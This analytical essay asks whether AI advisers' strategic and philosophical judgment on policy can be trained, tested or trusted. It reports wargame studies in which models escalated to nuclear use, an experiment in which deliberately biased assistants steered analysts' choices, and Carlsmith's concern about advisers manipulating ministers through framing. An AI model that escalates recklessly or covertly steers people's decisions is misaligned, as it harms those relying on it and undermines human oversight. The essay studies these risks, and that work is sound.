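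Payne concludes that the models recognised danger signals but still forecast restraint. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, yet forecast only a nuclear threat. This example is weaker than it looks because, by Payne's account, GPT-5.2 chose only a final warning, which a random accident then escalated. But Claude made a similar error, reading GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve. A rival government that had tolerated earlier delays might likewise react differently if it saw a one-year chance to get ahead.

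Winning is a poor measure of good advice, although developers could train a model on wins much as they train it on passed tests, because every game had a winner. Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of all the games it played. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, though always having a winner may discourage concessions. In one turn, Claude admitted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. Whether that was bad judgment depends on whether the aim is to win the game or to avoid a war.

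Earlier simulations also produced aggressive play. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that most models escalated, often suddenly, in wargames between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, cited by Payne, found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study is more informative than the others because it compares models with experts, but it used much older models.

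### Benchmarks without an answer key

Games take time to run, so other researchers have turned policy decisions into multiple-choice questions. The best-known set is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. It contains 66,473 questions, produced by swapping the countries in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to the paper, the questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures models' leanings and does not rank their advice.

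A later benchmark from the same two organisations found that those leanings can be unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each question five times with the options in a different order. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

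Developers could train a model to answer consistently, which would remove one obvious defect. But this would not make the answers good, because a model that recommended a nuclear threat every time would also be perfectly consistent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

The leanings also varied with the question. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that in the 2025 benchmark all the models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France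 than for China and Russia. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks cover different actions and models, but they show that a test on one kind of policy reveals little about another. Some differences between countries may also be sensible, because real nuclear doctrines differ.

The multiple-choice format hides some of the models' ability to think of options. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. A good diplomat would often suggest the same. But the benchmark has no answers from human experts, so it can't show whether they would answer the same questions more consistently or more wisely.

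### What expert readers can judge

When there is no answer key, the usual alternative is to have experts judge the advice without knowing who wrote it. AI now does well on such tests. *Can AI Write Better Reports Than Experts?* describes an experiment by the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development and SWPS University in which AI-written evaluation reports scored 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 and expert-written ones scored 3.8 to 4.1. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen American professors made 2,918 comparisons between answers to contract law questions. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75 per cent of the time, and flagged 3.5 per cent of AI answers as harmful, against 12.1 per cent of human ones. In an older experiment by Safaei and Longo, panels of retired senior public servants found AI briefing notes of little use on their own.

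These are real gains in explaining, organising and arguing. But the Polish judges marked content and editing, and nobody checked whether the recommendations worked. The law professors judged short answers for students, in a field whose accepted rules they know. The minister's problem is closer to choosing which research idea to fund. According to a newsletter post, *AI sounds right. That's the problem*, blind reviewers in a Stanford trial preferred AI research ideas to human ones, but the ranking reversed after 43 experts had each spent more than 100 hours carrying the ideas out. If this secondhand account is accurate, training an adviser on experts' first impressions could make its advice worse. Drawing on two case studies, Yang and Zhu (2026) also warn in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis* that high-scoring answers can lack the reasoning a policy task requires.

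Comparisons of speed are easier to interpret but less relevant. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) describes a British government test in which an evidence review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 hours without it. Most of the saving came from scanning, analysing and summarising the studies, while choosing which ones to use took longer with AI.

Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes the strongest result on a strategic task. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and colleagues asked models and 346 experienced managers which of 30 new Kickstarter ventures would raise more money. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. This is evidence that AI can judge ventures from written descriptions.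 But the study tested only forecasts of what would happen, and an investor also wants to know whether the investment would change anything.

### Putting the parts together

Suppose every part of the licence analysis is correct. As in the earlier example, waiting a year lowers the risk of serious misuse by 7.5 percentage points. The minister judges that misuse would cause 200 units of harm and that a year without the new medicines would cause 12. Waiting therefore prevents an expected 0.075 × 200 = 15 units of harm and causes 12, so the government should wait.

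A separate part of the analysis puts the chance that a foreign company will release an equally capable model within the year at 60 per cent. If that happens, waiting prevents nothing. The expected saving from waiting therefore falls to 40 per cent of 15, or 6 units, and the government should license the model now. An adviser could get every number right, mention the foreign company only as a further risk to monitor, and wrongly recommend waiting. The parts interact, so somebody has to notice that the foreign forecast changes the value of waiting.

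The same calculation can be used to train a model to choose which questions to research. The recommendation changes when the chance of a foreign release passes 20 per cent, so that chance is worth researching carefully. A question is not worth researching if no plausible answer would change the recommendation. But a developer who rewarded a model for choosing questions this way would be relying on the combining step to be correct already.

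Developers could invent thousands of numerical exercises like this one and check the answers automatically. Real decisions don't come with a complete list of the factors and how they affect each other, so training on them would have to rely on expert opinion of the final advice. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition that separated advising from forecasting. A forecasting group supplied forecasts on five AI scenarios, people wrote advice based on them, and judges with experience in government and security graded the advice. An AI could be trained on such grades, but this would have all the weaknesses of training with a proxy grader.

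Another approach is to combine the parts by formula. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) scores each set of policies for the harm it prevents, its cost according to experts, and how the public sees it. A search algorithm looks for sets that do well on all three. The paper presents the results as starting points for policymakers. Someone still has to decide how to weigh cost against public support.

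### What structure does for human judgment

People have the same difficulty combining evidence, and there is some research on whether splitting a judgment helps them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli Army's recruitment interviews in 1956, after he found that interviewers' overall impressions predicted recruits' success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and independent thought. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall impressions. An overall impression formed after the separate scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

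Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended this to business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A board considering an acquisition, for example, would choose the main factors in advance, rate each one on its own evidence, and discuss the deal as a whole only after all the ratings were in. One aim is to reduce noise, the variation between judgments that ought to agree. When companies test for it, supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50 per cent or more. An AI adviser that changes its recommendation from run to run has a similar problem and might benefit from the same method.

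There is much less evidence for the method in strategic decisions than in hiring. The army later checked how well many of its recruits had performed. For the venture-capital firm that adopted the method, the article reports staff members' impressions and says that quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The method also leaves the last step to intuition. Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixed weights, partly because they can't account for interactions among the factors, like the one between delay and the foreign company.

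If AI supplied the parts, a human could make this final judgment, but it might not be very independent. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts AI assistants and secretly set each assistant to favour one side of four reasonable choices. The analysts picked the favoured side 86 per cent of the time, when an even split would have been normal. Only 15 per cent directly named the AI as the source of their reasoning. The experiment covered a single task and used assistants that Anthropic had deliberately biased. Adding a person also may not help where the AI is the better judge. In Csaszar's study, mixing human predictions with the AI's made the AI's predictions less accurate.

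### Is the combining step trainable?

The optimistic view is that combining the parts is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In the army's case, a plain average beat interviewers' overall impressions. When someone notices an interaction, such as the effect of a foreign release on the value of waiting, forecasters can answer a question about it and developers can score their answers. An AI that had worked through thousands of past decisions might know the common interactions better than any minister's staff. On this view, developers could build a good adviser mostly with existing methods, and its remaining errors would be the kind human advisers also make.

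A sceptic would reply that somebody has to notice the interaction before anyone can score it. Averaging the factors works when each one adds to or subtracts from the total, but fails when one cancels another. The hardest part of the licence decision may be seeing that it is more about foreign competition than about medicine, and someone has to see this before listing the parts. Payne's models had separate steps for assessing the opponent and for forecasting, and still failed to carry a warning from one into the other.

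AI research has many of the same parts as strategic judgment. Researchers choose questions, predict results, estimate the effect of a change and weigh projects against each other. But if they combine these parts badly, the new model often scores worse than the old one, and they find out within weeks. Developers can therefore train an automated researcher on each part, then use the new model's scores to correct how it combines them. They can also train an AI on each part of policy advice, but they have no comparable score for its final recommendation.

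## Can philosophical judgment be trained or tested?

An AI adviser can learn from a minister's past choices how much risk of an epidemic the minister will accept for faster cures, but not whether the minister is right to accept it. Some decisions depend almost entirely on questions like the latter, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has argued for years that AI may become superb at science while staying poor at philosophy, because nobody knows how to give a model feedback on whether its philosophy is good. If Dai is right, premise 3 of the lag argument would hold for judgment about values even if developers solved forecasting.

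### Decisions that turn on philosophy

Suppose a government is considering rules against mistreating AI systems. A million copies are running, and the rules would cost people 1,000 units of benefit. If the copies can suffer, mistreating one is as bad as a person losing a hundredth of a unit. If they can't, it doesn't matter. If the chance that they can suffer is 5 per cent, the rules would prevent an expected 500 units of harm, which isn't worth the cost. If the chance is 20 per cent, they would prevent an expected 2,000 units, which is.

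A forecaster can't estimate that probability in the usual way, because no event will resolve the question. Scientists could learn exactly how the system works and still disagree about whether such a system can feel pain. The figure of a hundredth of a unit also comes from a moral view.

Decisions that bind future generations raise a different problem. A treaty that permanently divided up the Solar System might save later generations from a war over it, but would also hold them to the moral views of the people who signed it. In a 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argues that trying to lock in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone can see them. This is persuasive if moral views tend to improve. But one worry raised on LessWrong is that values change more like a random walk, and look like progress only because each generation judges the past by its own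 standards. If so, leaving later generations free to change their minds is worth much less. Historical evidence can't easily settle the matter, because both sides can agree on how values changed and still disagree about whether the changes were improvements.

AI will also create cases that familiar concepts don't clearly cover. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to such cases. Philosophers revise general principles and intuitions about particular examples in light of each other until they fit together. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is most worried about the concept of manipulation. Suppose an AI adviser can predict that a minister will refuse a licence if the adviser describes the dangers first, and grant it if the adviser describes the cures first. Neither order involves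 a lie. The adviser can't solve the problem by asking the minister which order to use, because the wording of that question could also decide the answer.

Carlsmith would leave some questions, such as how to govern space, until better AI can help. He thinks manipulation is more urgent, because the AI systems people would use to work on the other questions could already manipulate them. But he also warns against exaggerating the role of philosophy, since an AI doesn't need sophisticated ethics to know that it shouldn't kill people or hide its aims. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and he thinks the mistakes to fear are the ones nobody can undo.

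### Why philosophy gives no training signal

Dai's first premise is that there is no agreed method for telling good philosophy from bad. Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that no established method can answer. *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, suggests that when thinkers found reliable methods for studying some aspect of the world, that study became a separate science, such as physics or biology, while questions without such methods remained part of philosophy.

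Even a precisely stated question can lack an agreed answer to test against. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a volunteer to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? In a hundred runs, about 50 tosses land heads, so some philosophers say a half. But there are about 150 awakenings, of which only about 50 follow heads, so others say a third. Both counts are correct, and more runs wouldn't show which one she should use. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is a third. A commenter on another post complains that people defend a third so stubbornly that they end up believing absurdities.

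Unlike a mathematical proof, which can end a dispute, every philosophical argument invites a counterargument. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument would be enough to settle a philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a computer that may keep editing its answer forever. Even if it reaches the right answer and stops changing it, nobody watching can tell that the answer is final.

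The second premise is that developers therefore have no good training signal. Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares philosophy to hands, which image generators at the time often drew with four or six fingers even when the rest of the picture was excellent. The generators had seen few good pictures of hands and a great many poor ones. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, and much of the text labelled "philosophy" is no help. But developers could photograph more hands, and anyone can spot an extra finger, whereas nobody can produce good philosophy quickly or recognise it so easily. Dai says in a later comment that image generators have since become much better at hands. One would expect this, since mistakes in hands are easy to spot.

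One commenter asked whether Dai meant that good philosophy might exist in the training text but be hard to pick out, or that people might have no clear idea of what good philosophy is. Dai was unsure and gave some weight to both. A company could solve the first problem by paying philosophers to choose examples, but no amount of money would solve the second.

Dai argues that a proxy grader trained on philosophers' ratings would capture only part of their skill. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. A model might learn to evaluate, and developers could then search for the arguments it rated highest. Dai accepts that this could work but sees no reason to be confident that it will. There are few examples of people inventing important arguments, and the changes in how people reason happen in their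 heads. A philosopher who finds that a favourite argument depended on an ambiguous word may distrust similar arguments for years and never write down why.

Dai concludes that AI may advance science without comparable progress in philosophy. The best-known illustration of this is a hypothetical humanity with the science and technology of 1960 but the philosophy of 1460. Many European rulers of 1460 thought it right to execute heretics, and by 1960 states had thousands of nuclear weapons. The illustration comes from a short LessWrong note, which its writer later replaced with *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026).

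In one of Dai's near-term examples, people use AI to permanently lock in their current religious or political values, partly to prove their loyalty to those values. In another, AI systems built to persuade produce bad philosophical arguments that people can't resist. He considers bad economic policy less dangerous because countries can usually recover from it. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, he adds that if AI were ahead of people in most fields but behind in philosophy, it would probably be too late to pause unless the AI systems recognised this weakness and its implications. He expects them to lack this strategic competence too, though he thinks that gap may be easier to fix.

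The step from the first premise to the second is the weakest part of the argument. People who can't settle a question may still tell better answers from worse ones. Philosophers who disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem would all reject a paper that miscounted the awakenings. Penalizing only such mistakes in training would still improve a model, though the model might never learn which answer was right.

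### Is philosophy just another science?

If philosophy needs the same reasoning as science, an AI that automates one should be able to automate the other. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, gives the best support for this view, although he wasn't writing about AI. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson holds that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. Its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers instead of through a few visionaries. If so, many copies of an AI could work on it in parallel. The post explores this view to give it a hearing, but considers Dai more likely to be right.

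Dai replies that if philosophy were an ordinary science, people would understand it about as well as they understand other sciences. Mathematics has formal foundations in logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that favours simple explanations and drops those that predict badly. Both are imperfect, but Dai sees nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

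This reply proves less than it seems to, because developers train models on physics problems with known answers, not with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Another commenter on LessWrong made a more damaging objection: the world corrects scientific mistakes. An AI that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at whatever it was doing, but an AI that decided it had a moral duty to spread some strange creed might succeed at spreading it. The objection applies to human movements too, some of which have been very successful and badly wrong.

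Bentham's Bulldog answers that people have learned some philosophy without any such correction. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet philosophers have come to reject views that serious thinkers once held, such as logical positivism, roughly the view that a claim nobody could verify has no meaning. AI might likewise acquire philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent, but admits that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started from mistaken intuitions would end up with consistent but mistaken beliefs. The estimate also doesn't cover when such AI would be built, and the lag argument depends on that timing.

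The answer also depends on what philosophy is for. Dai and Williamson treat it as building theories that answer questions. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought its proper work was to clarify language and clear up confusions. A commenter on LessWrong argued that AI may soon match the best people by this standard, because models are already good at criticising and clarifying text and companies have strong reasons to make them better at it.

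Clarifying terms would be useful to a government writing rules on AI welfare. An adviser could point out that a ban on "harming" an AI might cover damaging its files, frustrating its goals or making it suffer, and some of the disagreement might disappear once everyone saw the difference. But the government would still have to decide whether it matters if a system that feels nothing has its goals frustrated.

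### Learning from people who disagree

Models have already read most published philosophy, and people can rate their arguments. A commenter on Dai's post about hands asked why this wouldn't be enough to train philosophical judgment. Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy by default, since it would know very well how people reason. He thinks the harder problem is getting it to use that ability. For example, there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse after reflection. An AI that reasoned differently would be making no mistake by its own standards.

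For this reason Carlsmith calls his goal "human-like" philosophy, and compares teaching it to raising someone in a culture. He suggests collecting examples in which a person must apply a principle to a real, unfamiliar case, as nurses and judges regularly do. These examples may teach more than academic papers.

Dai objects that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that a superhuman AI could learn to produce arguments that raters find convincing whether or not they are sound. He also points out that philosophers disagree so much that much of what they have written must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AI reproduce all the traditions together, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith acknowledges that his emphasis on what people would endorse doesn't avoid this choice, because different people might endorse different things.

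Bentham's Bulldog proposes to move beyond human raters in steps. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers would grade one generation of AI on how well it reasons, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with its conclusions. That generation would grade the next, and so on. Motwani and colleagues used a similar gap between judging and writing to improve short stories, but human readers could check the finished stories. In philosophy, errors could build up unnoticed. If each round of grading had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a bias that later graders couldn't see, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such bias after ten rounds.

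To guard against this, Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several lines of AI and trusting the answers they agree on. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they would tend to make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same human writing could all learn the same mistakes.

### Would anyone pay for it?

AI companies have stronger reasons to automate science than philosophy, but they may have indirect reasons to work on philosophy too. Philosophical confusion might hold up research they want done, or they might need to evaluate work that no experiment can check. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In the first, success means improving a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In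 conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or formal methods, so they judge the work mainly by thinking about it. He counts philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate as conceptual.

Alignment research includes both of the last two kinds. An empirical project might test whether a training method makes a model admit its mistakes more often. A conceptual project might examine whether an argument that a future model will be safe has a hidden gap, when nobody can build the model to check. Like Lermen, Carlsmith notes that research on AI capabilities is easier to evaluate because it has more numbers to improve.

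But Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that automating the empirical part would help with the conceptual part. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, such as tests of whether people with AI assistants catch errors planted in an argument. Difficulties in evaluating research would also slow other profitable kinds of automation, so companies would have reasons to solve them. Carlsmith warns that the solutions might come too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

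Empirical research sometimes requires conceptual work. A critic gave the example of a biologist whose two measurements of the same thing disagree. She may conclude that the result depends on context, when in fact one method relies on an unstated false assumption. Finding that assumption is conceptual work. If automated researchers were bad at it, their empirical research would suffer too, so developers would notice the weakness earlier and have a commercial reason to fix it.

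Philosophy might still lack the feedback available in other areas. For forecasts and safety arguments, developers can practise on shorter or older cases whose outcomes they know, but Carlsmith notes that ethics never provides such feedback. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion similarly distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, and developers could select for it in artificial settings where they know the truth. Strong competence covers questions with no factual test at all, such as what makes a moral claim true. The participant expected AI to have some weak competence by the time it approached strong superintelligence, but made no such claim about strong competence. Much of the licence decision needs only weak competence, though judging the moral status of AI systems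 needs the strong kind.

Another participant put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%", where competent means that the AI "wouldn't cause existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence". This is a fairly low bar, since an AI could meet it without knowing the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. The estimate assumes that the AI is trying to do what people want and that its developers have made no special effort to teach it philosophy. The participant based the estimate mostly on Dai's arguments, and partly on OpenAI's o1, then the leading model, which was far better in subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than at free-response writing. Much stronger models have appeared since, and writing an English essay is only loosely related to philosophy, so the figure is best read as one informed person's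 guess.

### What a test can measure

Most opinions about how good AI is at philosophy today rest on experience of using it. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, based on impression rather than measurement. MacAskill and Wiblin discuss how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Kaufman, who has noticed many colleagues sympathising with those who use AI in their research, though they seem to feel a need to make excuses. A professional philosopher can find a model useful even if most of its arguments are bad, because a philosopher can recognise and discard the bad ones, which a minister often can't do.

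Tests can properly measure some parts of philosophical judgment. Examiners can check whether an argument is valid, whether it represents an opponent's view accurately, and whether a proposed counterexample contradicts the theory. They can also check consistency. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says suffering matters whoever experiences it, then ignores animal suffering because animals can't talk. Another simple check is to reorder the options. A model whose view of AI suffering changed as a result would be no more reliable than the models that wavered over nuclear escalation. As with forecasts, a model could pass all these checks and still be wrong.

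A stronger test compares a model's conclusions with those of experts. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning the models hadn't seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Developers could also test whether a model trained on older texts finds the objections that later persuaded philosophers, much as forecasters are tested on resolved questions. This would measure how well AI predicts the arguments that experts come to accept, which is a real skill and perhaps a large part of philosophical judgment.

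But experts can be wrong together. In 1460 a panel of learned Europeans would probably have marked down an argument for religious freedom, and a model trained to match their judgments would have learned to do the same. Dai replied to the commenter that testers can't include whole classes of problems that nobody has noticed yet. The 1460 panel, for example, probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the rights of machines.

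Carlsmith suggests watching what models do when given time to reflect on their own views. Researchers could show several copies of a model the same moral cases in different orders and compare their final views. If the order changed those views, a government would have good reason not to rely on any of them. Agreement would show that the process is stable, but people would still have to decide whether they endorse the result.

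The researcher Carl Shulman has a more ambitious plan, which Bentham's Bulldog calls arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would compare the systems' records in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. The plan gives philosophy an indirect training signal by using success on questions with known answers as evidence about how to reason on questions without them.

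The plan's weakness is that the contest may not distinguish between the styles that matter. An AI that relies on intuitions about suffering and one that relies on simple moral principles could make equally good forecasts and prove the same theorems, because neither task depends on their moral starting points. Both could have excellent records and still give the government opposite advice on whether to protect a million copies of an AI system. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this possibility and suggests combining the views of the best performers, which helps if their errors cancel out. The government would still need to decide how much weight to give each one, and it couldn't do that from their records.

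## How long would it take to justify trusting an AI adviser on policy?

An AI adviser could become as good as the best human advisers without anyone being able to tell. To trust it, a careful decision-maker needs evidence that separates a good adviser from a lucky one, and a short record can easily be good by luck. Suppose ten companies each sell ministers an adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time. After five decisions, each adviser has an 8 per cent chance of having been right every time, so there is a better than even chance that at least one company will have a perfect record to advertise.

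### Why policy gives weak feedback

The British government ran its Growth Vouchers scheme, which helped firms pay for business advice, as a large randomised trial because, as the minister admitted, nobody knew whether it would work. Ten years later, the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped design the trial, reported that it had worked up to a point. The Innovation Growth Lab reported that the follow-up period in a Dutch trial of innovation vouchers might still be too short to show an effect on firms' productivity.

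These were favourable cases because a lottery created a comparison group. The licence decision has none. If the minister waits and no epidemic follows, the advice to wait may have prevented one, or it may have delayed new medicines for nothing. Good advice on the licence is also little evidence of good advice on the minister's next big decision, which might be about a treaty or a bank failure.

The results of advice also depend on how well people carry it out, which makes the advice harder to judge. Suppose the adviser recommends a staged release with audits, the regulator fails to hire enough auditors, and a criminal misuses the model. One evaluator might blame the regulator, while another might say a good adviser would have known the regulator was short of staff.

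### Counting the decisions

Suppose, generously, that a panel could look back at each decision and agree on whether the adviser had been right. The best human advisers are right 60 per cent of the time, and the government hopes that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time. It will accept a 5 per cent risk of approving an AI that is only as good as the humans, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of approving one that really is right 70 per cent of the time. The number of decisions it needs is

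n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]²

which is about 140. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. Over 140 decisions, an adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 84 right on average, and luck takes it to 94 or more about one time in twenty. An adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time averages 98, and reaches 94 about four times in five. So 94 is a reasonable pass mark. At 20 major decisions a year, the test takes seven years, and the panel must then wait for the last outcomes.

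| What the government wants to show | Decisions needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 65%, humans known to be right 60% | about 580 | 29 |
| AI right 70%, humans known to be right 60% | about 140 | 7 |
| AI right 80%, humans known to be right 60% | about 35 | under 2 |
| 70% against 60%, both measured, on different decisions | about 560 | 28 |
| 70% against 60%, both measured, on the same decisions | about 120 | 6 |

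The last two rows drop the assumption that the government already knows how often its human advisers are right. If the AI advises on some decisions and people advise on others, the government needs about 280 of each. If both advise on the same decisions, it needs about 120, because an unusually hard case then affects both. Only the decisions where one is right and the other is wrong are evidence of which is better. The figure of 120 assumes that only the AI is right in 15 of every 100 decisions and only the humans are right in 5. If the two advisers' mistakes were unrelated, the government would need about 280 decisions even with this method.

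*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using AI, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. A government would find this harder to do, because when its advisers disagree, it follows only one of them and never learns how the other's advice would have turned out. Only those disagreements can show which adviser is better. The government could toss a coin whenever its advisers disagree and compare the results of following each one. That might be acceptable for small grants, but hardly for the licence.

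Seven years is too short an estimate for several reasons. Decisions taken in the same year often share causes, as forecasting questions do. If the adviser's successes within each year had a correlation of only 0.1, the test would take about twenty years. The AI will also change during the test. A seven-year record that ended today would have begun with GPT-2 XL, which is far weaker than today's models. Finally, even an adviser that is right more often than people could make a single terrible recommendation that outweighs many good ones. To be 95 per cent sure that an adviser makes disastrous mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, the government would have to see about 300 decisions in a row without one, which would take fifteen years.

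A seven-year test that began now would end in late 2033, five years after the date by which Altman expects an automated AI researcher. If such a test were the only way to justify trust, AI research would almost certainly be automated first.

### Faster ways to earn trust

Short-term forecasts provide the quickest evidence. An AI can answer 140 questions in an afternoon, most of its answers can be scored within three months, and the best systems already have good records on such questions. Those records don't show whether the same systems can forecast five years ahead or predict the effects of a refusal. A government could test part of this by checking whether the systems that do best on three-month questions also do best on one-year and two-year questions. If they did, the government would have some reason to expect the ranking to hold at five years.

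Researchers can test an AI on historical decisions without waiting years for the outcomes, but the AI may remember what happened, and nobody knows what would have followed a different choice. Randomised trials that have finished but not yet been published avoid both problems. Researchers could give an AI the plan for a scheme like Growth Vouchers, ask what effect it will have, and compare the answer with the unpublished result. As with training on such trials, accurate predictions would be little evidence that the AI could judge unusual policies such as the licence.

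Blind expert ratings are faster still. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), experts on Chinese social security ranked policy recommendations without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. There were only three experts, and having them rank more recommendations wouldn't have removed any bias they shared. Ratings also show what experts think of advice before anyone has tried it, and in the Stanford trial of research ideas, that opinion reversed once people had carried out the ideas. Raters could show that their judgment is reliable by rating old proposals whose results they don't know, but that has the same difficulties as using historical cases.

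Governments could also randomly give some officials an AI and compare their decisions with those of officials without one. Researchers have begun to run such trials, mostly on work with clearer standards than policy advice. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland in which AI raised quality by 17 per cent and speed by 34 per cent on a documents task, but lowered quality by 12 per cent on a data task. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial in Los Angeles in which a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy on questions about public benefits by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. Researchers could mark those answers because eligibility rules are written down. An evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot among 1,000 staff at Britain's business department found that it saved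 most users time but, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), found no evidence that this raised productivity.

The most ambitious trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. Another got the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and a third got the course alone. Districts with a larger share of judges in the first group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Parties appealed slightly less often, and the quality of the written judgments, rated partly by an AI model, rose slightly.

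That is good evidence about speed, but appeals are a weaker measure of whether the judges decided correctly, since a well-written judgment might persuade a losing party to give up even when the judge was wrong. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology quoted in *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), says it isn't clear that the quality of justice is better. The same article reports that about a fifth of the judges' prompts delegated a substantial part of the work, for example by asking what the best decision would be. Such experiments also need many participants. Mehmood and colleagues point out that experiments are rarely large enough to detect effects on courts' actual output, and theirs included about half of the country's trial judges. A trial of ministers couldn't be that large, because no country has a thousand of them.

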